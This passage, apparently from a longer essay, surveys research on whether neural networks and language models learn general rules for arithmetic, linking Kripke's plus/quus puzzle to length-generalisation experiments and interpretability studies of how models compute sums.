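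*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) shows how a network can learn two functions for the same sign. The researchers trained a small transformer on equations that each began with a symbol for the speaker. Every operator had two interpretations, so the same sign between 3 and 2 could mean addition and give 5, or subtraction and give 1. The researchers randomly chose one interpretation of each operator to count as true, and some speakers used the true interpretations much more often than others.

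They then trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer, using speakers who had never appeared with the operator being tested. The probes recovered the "true" answer in at least 92 per cent of cases and the "false" one in at least 79 per cent, whether or not the speaker was usually truthful. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation in at most 48 per cent. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then selects one according to the speaker. The probes show that both answers were present, but not that the network used them this way. In this experiment "true" was only a label for what one group of speakers tended to write, so nothing in the equations could make one interpretation of an operator a mistaken version of the other.

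Large pretrained models provide a different kind of evidence, because they can already do ordinary addition. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six of them prompts containing sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. All six could continue the pattern, and they were more accurate when the prompt contained more examples. With 16 examples, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 gave the expected off-by-one answer in 86 per cent of cases.

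Gemma's attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six of these heads with those the same heads had produced for a prompt of ordinary sums. The model went back to standard addition and got every sum right, whereas changing six random heads made little difference. Ye and colleagues infer that the model first works out the ordinary sum and then adds 1. They found the same mechanism in base-8 addition, where answers that look wrong in base 10 are correct. At least in this part of the model, the same process is used to follow a false pattern and an unfamiliar notation.

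The evidence favours the view that Gemma used the same sign for a different function. It could still add, and it used addition to produce the false answers. But the examples were in a prompt and did not change Gemma's parameters, whereas a network trained from the start on a false rule has no earlier knowledge of the true one to build on. For Krestnikov's networks, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that they learned two ways of continuing the same problem. It does not show that they were wrong about multiplication, because the experiments did not establish that the sign meant multiplication to them.

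Researchers could test this by posing a multiplication problem without the × sign. If a language model has learned the false rule and writes 3 × (2 + 5) = 11, they could ask it how many marbles are in three bags that each contain 2 red and 5 green marbles. If the model answered 21, it would still be able to multiply and would have learned only an odd notation. If it answered 11, the error would extend beyond notation to quantities, and it would be much harder to argue that the model was right about some other function.

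## Adding numbers longer than any in training

Krestnikov's coherent false rules gave different answers from the true ones on the training problems. Two rules can also agree on every training example and differ only on cases outside the training data. For addition, the obvious cases are larger numbers, so researchers train networks on sums up to a certain length and test them on longer ones to see whether they have learned a general rule. These experiments resemble a philosophical puzzle about what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus".

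### Plus and quus

Kripke set out the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which interprets Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose that a person has never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks them for 68 + 57, and they answer 125. An imaginary sceptic suggests that they have always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57

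x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has worked out fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic says that if they want to go on using "plus" as before, they should answer 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but he argues that if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false. Their past answers do not make it false. An instruction they have memorised, such as to count two piles together, does not either, because the sceptic can give "count" an equally odd meaning that matches the usual one only for small piles.

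The sceptic asks only whether the person's word stands for plus or quus. This does not cast doubt on arithmetic, because 68 + 57 must be 125 and 68 quus 57 must be 5, whichever function the person means.

### What could rule out quus

Many philosophers have looked for the missing fact in people's dispositions. Before anyone asked about 68 + 57, the person was already disposed to answer 125, and perhaps that disposition makes it true that they meant addition. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) is that people's dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. A version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers fits everything a person is disposed to do. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could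 get it there intact. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without being changed, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add such numbers.

People can also be disposed to make mistakes. If someone always forgets to carry and gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19, the theory seems to imply that they mean a function for which 28 is correct. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only the answers people reliably give when they are clear-headed should count. But a clear-headed person who meant some other function could also reliably give sums, which would be the wrong answers for the function they meant. Kripke's main objection was that dispositions determine only what people will answer, not what they should answer given what "plus" means.

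Another reply is that addition is simpler than quaddition. David Lewis argued in 1983 that all cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, because quus does something different once the numbers get big. Kripke answered that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. People also do not seem to find out what they mean by comparing hypotheses about their past behaviour.

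In a solution he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke gave up looking for a fact about the individual that makes them mean addition. Instead, a community treats someone as meaning addition if their answers agree with other people's often enough and their mistakes look like failed attempts at the same procedure. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that humanity as a whole has also worked out only finitely many sums, so the same doubt arises about everyone together. Boghossian objected that complying with a community's standard is itself a case of following a rule, so the solution seems to rely on the kind of fact Kripke gave up looking for.

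### How this differs from doubt about induction

When Hume doubted induction, he assumed that everyone knows what it would mean for the future to resemble the past. Kripke's sceptic disputes this, since following quus is also a way of going on as before. The sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, but still maintains that nothing in these favours the answer 125. The argument is usually read as being about whether there is a fact of the matter, not whether people can know it, although the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg defends reading it as being about knowledge.

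These two questions are easier to keep apart for a network. Its parameters are fixed once training ends, and anyone can run it on 68 + 57 and see its output. The question about induction is whether training on short sums has produced a network that also gets long ones right, and experiments can answer it for any length they test. Kripke's question is whether a network that outputs 5 has made a mistake in addition or has computed quus correctly. Even perfect accuracy cannot settle that, because some version of quus first differs from addition just beyond the longest sum tested.

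### Marcus and the identity function

Marcus had argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the standard networks of the time could not extend a universal rule beyond the space of their training examples. The main example was the identity function, whose output equals its input. Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 expects 1111 to become 1111, but the networks tended to answer 1110.

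The reason lies in how training adjusts connections. Each digit had its own input unit and its own output unit, and a connection from an input unit changes in proportion to that unit's value:

change in weight ∝ error at the receiving unit × value of the input unit

The last input unit was 0 in every example, so its connections never changed. The last output unit learned to give 0 every time. The other output units learned to copy, but that did not help the last one, because each output unit had its own connections.

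Marcus accepted that a network could succeed if a single unit stood for the whole number, or if its designers built in operations that apply to any value of a variable. Transformers avoid part of the problem because they apply the same weights at every position in a text. But they must also tell positions apart, and a number longer than any in training has digits in positions where the network has never had to add.

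### A sudden collapse

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, use Kripke's argument to interpret how language models add longer numbers. They further trained six pretrained models, each on 50,000 additions of numbers up to a maximum length that depended on the model. They then tested each model on numbers one or two digits longer than its maximum, and on numbers three or four digits longer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

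The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models. "Number features" means that the researchers added information about each number's value to the model's input and trained its hidden states to encode details such as digit positions and carries. "Column labels" refers to a scheme called Abacus, which marks each digit with its place in its number so that the model can identify which digits belong in the same column.

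| Model | Longest numbers in training | Added structure | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | None | 94.67 | 15.85 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | None | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number features | 97.69 | 26.65 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | None | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number features | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
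| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Column labels | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | None | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number features | 99.11 | 33.55 | 8.18 |

Most of the models got nearly all sums right at the lengths they had trained on, but GPT-2 without added structure got only 30 per cent right. Its failure on longer sums therefore shows little about whether it can generalise to them.

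Barman and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the rule for addition should still add correctly beyond the training lengths, or at worst become gradually less accurate as it runs short of memory or precision. They take the sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that the models learned regularities tied to the range of their training data. They think the column labels support this too, because the labels only make one way of extending the examples more likely and contain no procedure for carrying.

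Independent slips, like the carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in larger models, cannot explain the drop. Llama-3.2-1B was right 94.44 per cent of the time on numbers of up to 15 digits. If it had slipped at the same rate on 17-digit sums, it would have got 91 to 94 per cent of them right, depending on the typical length of its training sums. It scored 0.10 per cent on 16 and 17 digits. A person who could add 15-digit numbers this well would be very unlikely to get almost every 17-digit sum wrong.

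But a model could fail on longer numbers even if it had learned the rule for adding digits, because it also has to line up more of them. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test combines lining up digits with adding them. The column labels raised Qwen3-0.6B from 0 to 72.85 per cent just beyond the trained range without giving it any information about carrying, so much of the original failure probably came from losing track of which digits belonged together.

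*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) provides more evidence for this explanation. Transformers trained only on addition with the digits reversed could not add numbers longer than those in training. Transformers also trained on longer examples of related tasks could add longer numbers, often as long as those in the other tasks. They had still seen no long additions, so at least part of what the first transformers lacked can be learned from other tasks.

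Barman and colleagues tried to separate representation from calculation with a probe. After ordinary training, the probe recovered the last digit of the sum from Llama's hidden states 12.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. With number features it succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time, yet the model's accuracy in adding much longer numbers hardly improved. However, the probe used numbers from 0 to 999, so it does not show how the model represented numbers of 18 or 19 digits.

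The networks in these experiments fit short sums but did not handle long ones, which is good evidence that they had not learned a general method of addition. This evidence does not depend on Kripke's quus argument, which applies equally to a person who adds perfectly and so gives no reason to expect accuracy to collapse on longer sums.

### Supplying the rule

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues included the rule in the prompt, an ordinary method of column addition written as a repeated procedure. At each step the model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, put the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, and remove the last digits from both numbers. It had to write out the state of the calculation after every step and give the sum at the end.

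Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but only 39 of 100 with 35 digits. The researchers had turned off its thinking mode, which would have let it reason at length first. In this case the decline is close to what independent slips would produce. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns as a five-digit one, so the expected accuracy is

0.90⁷ ≈ 0.48

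Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 0. The same calculation would give 25 per cent, so a constant error rate does not explain the drop.

Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. According to the paper's appendix, even a more lenient marking scheme found no correct records, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Either way, Qwen mostly did not get its answers from the procedure. For 55900 + 40560, it removed the digits correctly in its steps but recorded every digit of the answer as 0, then gave the right sum, 96460. Across a thousand problems of different lengths, it removed digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of steps, but its carries were right only about half the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry.

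Barman and colleagues take this as a failure to apply a rule even when the rule is in the model's context. That is a fair description of how Qwen handled the written procedure, but it does not show that Qwen lacked a general method for addition. Qwen evidently reached the answer another way, and what it wrote reveals little about how general that method was.

*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* questions whether a model can be judged by its working. A teacher forgives a child's slip in a long multiplication if the written steps show the right method, but a language model's steps are just more output and may not be how it got its answer. The post also suggests that people probably make errors too when the numbers are long enough, but gives no data. If so, a gradual decline like Qwen's does not distinguish a model from a person who knows the rule.

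Larger quantities led to more errors even when a model had found the right formula by itself. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B a word problem and asked for a general expression, such as (a − b − c)d for the income from eggs left over after breakfast and baking. The model then had to apply its expression to a new story with the same structure. Of the 191 problems for which its expression was correct, it got 181 right with ordinary quantities and 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. Its expressions were correct in both cases, so the additional errors came from applying them.

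### From three digits to five thousand

*To Infinity and Beyond*, by Malach, Saremi and colleagues at Apple (October 2025), extended addition much further by giving networks a simple memory tool, which let them move a pointer along the text and read the digit under it. The team trained several kinds of network on written step-by-step additions of numbers with up to five digits. Two of them, a Mamba model and an older design called an LSTM, then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Both read text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. A transformer trained in the same way failed on longer numbers. When the team removed the written steps or the tool, the networks could add numbers hardly any longer than those in training.

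Good results on long random sums can still hide a failure. The Neural GPU, a network from 2015, learned binary addition from numbers of up to 20 digits and could add random numbers of 2,000 digits. Later tests found that it failed on much shorter numbers with a regular structure, such as those that make one carry travel a long way. In a random binary sum, a column passes on a carry only when its two digits differ, which happens half the time. The chance that 30 columns in a row will do so, starting from a given place, is

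(1/2)³⁰ ≈ 1 in a billion

so random tests would almost never include such a case.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, therefore also tested numbers made of one repeated digit. At each step, their network reads the symbol in one square of a grid, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring square. It learned by imitating a program that added numbers of at most three digits by the school method. The training data included what the program wrote and where it moved, but not its internal states. The network then added decimal numbers of up to 2,450 digits before the computer ran out of memory.

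A year later, the same researchers reached 5,000 digits, again after training on numbers of at most three digits. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) used 250 worked examples for decimal addition and 25 for binary. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines took more than 50 million steps, and the successful networks got every step right. They report that position codes, written-out steps and changes of format had let transformers add numbers two to seven times as long as those in their training.

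The researchers also built versions of quus, including a controller for binary addition that matched every step of the program on numbers of up to three digits but stopped too early on longer ones. Even a complete set of short examples could not have distinguished it from correct addition. It needed 14 internal states, compared with 11 for correct addition. Some of the networks were large enough to implement the false version, yet under most of the settings tried, they learned correct addition, as far as the tests could show. Since the short examples fit both versions, something about the networks and how they were trained made correct addition the more likely result. This resembles the appeal to simplicity, except that it explains what the networks learned and does not give a reason to think it correct.

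Papazov and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and calculate a length such that, if the two agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on all inputs. Establishing that a network adds correctly at every length therefore requires examining how it works, not just testing it. The researchers extracted a small table of states and actions from each of several trained networks and proved that each table adds numbers of any length correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers checked them. The result applies to the network itself only if its hidden states keep following the table indefinitely, which the tests support but do not prove.

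This is the strongest evidence so far that networks can learn addition in general, but the setup helped them a lot. They were trained on demonstrations of a program carrying out the school method, so they did not have to discover it from sums and answers. The grid also gave them as much memory as they needed and let them read one digit at a time.

### Why a finite rule can be enough

He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, offer an explanation of why some learners extend a rule and others do not. What matters, they argue, is what a learner's next action depends on. In column addition, it can depend on just two digits and a carry. There are

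10 × 10 × 2 = 200

combinations of these in decimal, and all of them occur in sums of three-digit numbers. A learner that responds only to the combination in front of it meets almost nothing new in a 5,000-digit sum. If its action also depends on which column it is in, then the fourth column is new, and short sums leave open what it should do there. The false controllers that Papazov and colleagues built do something similar, because they keep track of how far they have gone.

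The network that He and Wu built can check whether two moments match but has no access to its own position. It had an external record of past inputs and learned binary addition from inputs and answers alone. When trained on sums up to ten symbols long, it learned what the paper calls a quus, a function that gave correct answers for the sums in training but made errors on longer ones, more often in the higher digits. After training on sums of up to 20 symbols, these errors nearly disappeared, and the networks added at least 99.2 per cent of pairs of 100-digit binary numbers correctly.

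He and Wu present this as an answer to Kripke's sceptic. They prove that if a learner of this kind has a limited number of internal states, getting every sum right up to some length guarantees that it will get every sum right that its memory can hold. The limit on states is essential, because a learner with enough extra states could count the digits and change its answers after a certain point. So the short sums rule out quus only if the learner is also restricted, much as Marcus thought a network needed suitable structure to begin with.

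The answer also applies only to numbers that fit in the machine's memory. Beyond that range the machine starts to make errors, and the sceptic can ask whether it was adding and ran out of memory, or was computing a function that matches addition only up to that size. He and Wu can reply that the same controller works over a longer range when they give it a larger memory. This reply is better than Blackburn's reply about the glass, because researchers can enlarge the memory and leave the rule unchanged, which nobody can do with a person's brain. But it still does not explain why the answers beyond the range should count as mistakes.

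### Arriving at zero

A rule can also be extended to a number that is missing from the training data but no larger than the numbers in it. Zero is an interesting example because people took so long to accept it as a number. The Babylonians used a mark for an empty place in a numeral, but no one formally defined zero as a number until the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta did in 628. Frege also raised zero as a problem for Mill's account of arithmetic.

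Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained networks on 10,000 additions and subtractions of single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No problem contained a zero, and no answer was zero, but 0 could appear as the last digit of an answer such as 10. The test problems all involved zero as a number, as in 3 − 3 = 0 or 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. None of the networks learned to solve them, however well they did on problems without zero. The largest network in the main experiment had 124 million parameters, the same as GPT-2 and far fewer than current language models have.

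A few examples made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems involved zero, a network previously trained on English text got more than 60 per cent of the test problems right. With 1,024 such problems, it got more than 90 per cent right. Although the researchers had removed numerals and mathematical symbols from the text, training on it still roughly halved the number of examples the network needed.

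Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. The networks performed best without digits in the middle of the range and worst without 0 or 9. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. This pattern suggests that much of the difficulty comes from being at the end of the range, although the paper calls zero a special case. A network may handle a missing 5 by interpolating between 4 and 6 rather than by using a general rule, and this would be harder with 0 or 9, which each have only one neighbour.

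It is less clear that the networks lacked the concept of zero. Their training data included problems such as 1 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 4, where anyone working from left to right passes through zero without writing it down. Nothing in the data showed what the symbol 0 meant as a number to be added, although a person who understood why 10 ends in 0 could have guessed. The researchers also tested two billion-parameter models already trained on ordinary arithmetic, including many zeros, but gave them new symbols for all the digits. These models failed too, so at least in their case, the difficulty was probably in connecting a familiar number with a new symbol that they had seen only at the end of longer answers.

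## How language models compute a sum internally

A model that adds two-digit numbers correctly may have stored the answers or may be calculating them, and researchers often cannot tell which from the answers alone. Several groups have therefore looked inside language models for the parts that produce the answer. They mostly study open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and numbers short enough to be a single token. Their results bear on frequency independence and generality because, if one component helps with thousands of different sums, the model can use what it learned from common sums on rare ones. The researchers disagree about whether such components together amount to a method of addition.

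### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it processed addition problems. By about layer 19 of 32, the probes could detect almost perfectly whether each column of a sum produced a carry. They could also pick out the sum from ten neighbouring numbers. The correct answer became the model's top-ranked token only later, between layers 23 and 31. Yan takes this order as evidence that the model computes its answers rather than recalling them.

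Probes alone cannot establish how a model computes a sum, because the model may not use the information they detect. Even if a model looked up 358 + 467 in a stored table, a probe could read the sum, and perhaps the carries, from its hidden state.

Researchers therefore intervene on the model, often by activation patching, which Ye and colleagues used on Gemma's attention heads. Researchers save a component's output while the model works on one problem and insert it while the model works on another. If the component contributes to the answer, the second answer should shift towards the first.

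Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, measured this shift for every component of several models. Suppose that the saved output comes from 21 + 17, which is 38, and that they insert it while the model works on 226 − 68, which is 158. With P for probabilities before the change and P* for those after it,

effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

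If the change raised the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowered the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40, the two terms would be 4 and 1, and the effect would be 2.5. A component whose output matched the answer perfectly but had no influence on later layers would leave both probabilities unchanged, so its effect would be 0.

### A bag of heuristics

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains neurons, which process the information at one position in the text. Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads in Llama-3-8B copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers kept only the components with large effects and fixed the others at their average output, the model retained 96 per cent of its performance. Keeping about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons,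 in each later layer was enough.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they put it ahead of the alternatives, though no single neuron picks it out as the answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one pattern, but a match required only a 60 per cent overlap between the problems that most activated the neuron and those that fitted the pattern.

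They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, a larger drop than on other problems. The model still solved many of these problems because neurons for other patterns also contributed to the right answer.

Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so a shortage of suitable neurons did not explain the errors. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. For example, a neuron for even numbers might fail to respond to 226.

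The heuristics also developed gradually. The researchers examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training and found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced. In grokking, by contrast, a general algorithm replaces memorised answers.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use heuristics rather than following an algorithm or memorising sums. These heuristics still make accuracy depend less on how often a particular sum appeared in training. For example, a neuron that responds whenever both numbers are even covers a quarter of all pairs, so it can contribute to the answer for a pair that rarely appeared.

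Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B further on multiplication and tested whether they used partial products, such as the 12 × 30 and 12 × 4 that people add to get 12 × 34. Training on multiplication made the models better at most kinds of partial product, but training on partial products made both models slightly or considerably worse at multiplication. Deng and colleagues infer that the models were not using partial products to multiply. Narrow training can damage other skills, so this inference is less secure than one from intervening on the models' internal computation.

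They propose that models instead learn links between some of the digits in a problem and some of the digits in the answer. In 61 × 32 = 1952, the final 2 depends only on the 1 and the 2 that end the two numbers, and the first digit depends mainly on the 6 and the 3. The 9 and the 5 depend on all four digits. Accuracy followed the same pattern, approaching 100 per cent for the first and last digits of an answer but staying below 10 per cent for some middle digits. The models also learned about equally well when the researchers added a constant to every correct answer, much as Krestnikov's networks learned false rules as readily as true ones.

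The school method of addition consists of links between symbols, since a child learns to write 5 and carry 1 on seeing 6 above 9. Deng and colleagues conclude that language models do not truly calculate, but that depends on whether the links a model learns together give the right answer for every pair of numbers.

### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Another line of research describes the hidden states for numbers as positions on circles. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that periodic features were critical to addition in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such features in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, none of which had extra training. They found that nine quantities describe much of what these models use from the hidden state for a number a. One is proportional to a. The other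 eight are the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) on four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the whole structure a helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the hidden state for the correct number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting a reconstruction of that state, built only from the helix's nine quantities, raised the score by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably does not capture everything the models represent about numbers.

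According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by combining the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, much as the small networks that learned modular addition combined angles. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and later neurons turn the result into scores for possible answers. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

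| Period | 36 | 59 | Total angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. The shorter periods separate them. Suppose that each possible answer c gets the score

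Σ cos(2π(c − 95)/T)

over the four periods, with equal weights. Then 95 scores 4.00, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. The closest rival below 100 is 85, with 3.81, because it has the same last digit. The straight-line part of the helix, which tracks overall size, helps to rule out 85 and also 195. A model that added this way should therefore be more likely to miss by ten than by one.

Researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 in 2025. As Beckmann and Queloz describe the result, one mechanism estimated the answer at roughly 92, another indicated that it ended in 95, and a third that it ended in 5. The first and third would be enough on their own, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate is off by 3, but any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

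Both accounts of 36 + 59 combine remainders with an estimate of size, and they partly overlap with the bag-of-heuristics account. For example, a neuron that responds when the sum is odd can be described as a heuristic or as part of a circle with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. The accounts still differ on how closely the neurons must coordinate. If a model adds by rotation, the neurons for each period must together give the right angle for every pair of numbers, whereas an unordered collection of heuristics only has to favour the right answer often enough.

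### Six months after August

Some evidence for coordination comes from questions about the calendar. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14 and converting 14 to February. Language models represent the months as a circle of twelve, but Llama-3.1-8B does not find the answer by moving halfway round it.

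They established this by exchanging parts of hidden states between problems. When they inserted the part that represented the answer to 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Inserting the corresponding part from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Parts taken from month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. For month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the exchange still recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases, which means that many of those errors arose after the addition.

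The model used the same mechanism for weekdays and hours. Most of the computation at layer 18 took place in 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the layer. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

The 28 neurons divide into groups whose activity repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to an angle that encodes the sum. The two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd sums from even ones, and without them the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer. For 36 + 59, leaving out period 2 lowers the score of 95 from 4 to 3 and raises the scores of 94 and 96 from 1.12 to 2.12.

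This is closer to a coordinated method than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. However, the researchers studied only one model in this detail. When they steered its answers about months by changing the angles directly, they had to make the changes ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests that later layers rely on more than the angles.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models use the same neurons for a sum written in digits, as a word problem or as a line of Python code. In three Llama models, they ranked neurons by their importance to each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

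Naganna and colleagues then tested problems that a model solved when they were written as code or in words but got wrong when they were written in digits. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one, which corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. They infer that the formats use the same circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state.

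That conclusion may be too strong. By these late layers, the neurons' activity already contains much of the answer, so copying that activity could supply the answer without repairing the calculation. The experiment still shows that the formats represent answers in compatible ways. The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between formats. In Llama-3-8B, only 53.9 per cent of the shared addition neurons matched exactly the same kinds of pattern in all three formats, although most of the others matched overlapping kinds.

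### Where the number codes come from

Different models use similar periods, but this may not mean that they have all learned the same arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how models represent numbers before doing any calculation with them. These periods appeared in every system examined, including large transformers, models of other designs and word vectors from the 2010s. They also appeared in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

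Round numbers are more common in text than their neighbours, so counts of how often each number appears rise and fall with a period of ten. A periodic pattern in a network's representation of numbers may therefore reflect only these counts, which contain no arithmetic.

Fu and colleagues tested whether a probe, a simple classifier, could recover a number's remainder from a representation of it. They scored accuracy from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. Probes on a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 96 for telling odd from even and 85 for the last digit. Probes did no better than chance on the list of counts or on an LSTM trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's period of 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

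A network's representation of numbers can have a period of ten without identifying their last digits. Suppose a network represents each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 8 then get a value one higher, on average, than numbers ending in 7, so the values have a pattern that repeats every ten. But 8, 17 and 26 all get the value 8, so no probe can recover their last digits from it.

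The researchers altered the training text to see what made the transformer's representation usable. In one version, they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each number appeared overall. The network still developed the three periods, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. In another, they moved numbers between passages, keeping sequences of numbers together but separating them from the words around them, and the probes' scores dropped substantially. Scores for periods 5 and 10 were also much lower when no passage contained more than two numbers.

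So whether a network learns a representation from which remainders can be read depends on which numbers occur together and which words surround them. These are still statistics of text, but they include relations between numbers, which counts of individual numbers omit. Training only on addition can also produce such a representation. When answers spanned several tokens, networks had to compute each token as a remainder after division by 1,000, and they developed circular representations. When each answer was a single token, the result depended on the training method.

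### Three tests for having a rule

A mechanism that only recorded frequencies would have trouble with pairs of numbers that never occurred in training, so one test is whether a model can add such pairs. A model that uses a collection of heuristics can pass this test. For example, the last digit of 36 + 59 depends only on the 6 and the 9. There are 100 such combinations of last digits, and each occurs in 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A model could learn all the combinations from a small share of those sums, then find the last digit of any other sum and combine it with a rough estimate of the sum's size to get the answer.

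The language models in these studies were probably trained on most two-digit sums, so their success on these sums does not show that they learned that arithmetic truths hold however often they appear in training data. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* provides better evidence by describing small models that solved two-digit problems withheld from training.

The same method does not extend easily to larger numbers. Even with the correct last digit, the estimate of the sum has to be within about 5 of the true value. That is an error of about 5 per cent for a sum of 95, but 0.0005 per cent for a sum near a million. A model therefore has to produce long answers in pieces, and the carry into each piece depends on digits further to the right. Heuristics can thus work throughout one range of numbers but not beyond it.

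A second test is whether other tasks reuse the mechanism. The same neurons help to answer "6 + 8 =" and questions about August, which a separate record of continuations for "6 + 8 =" would not explain. This reuse does not rule out a table of sums, since a model might convert August to 8 and look up 6 + 8. The cyclic activity of the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is stronger evidence against a table, because each neuron responds to many sums at regular intervals. These neurons also come close to meeting Martin Davies's condition for tacit knowledge of a rule, which is that a common internal cause should explain a whole family of answers.

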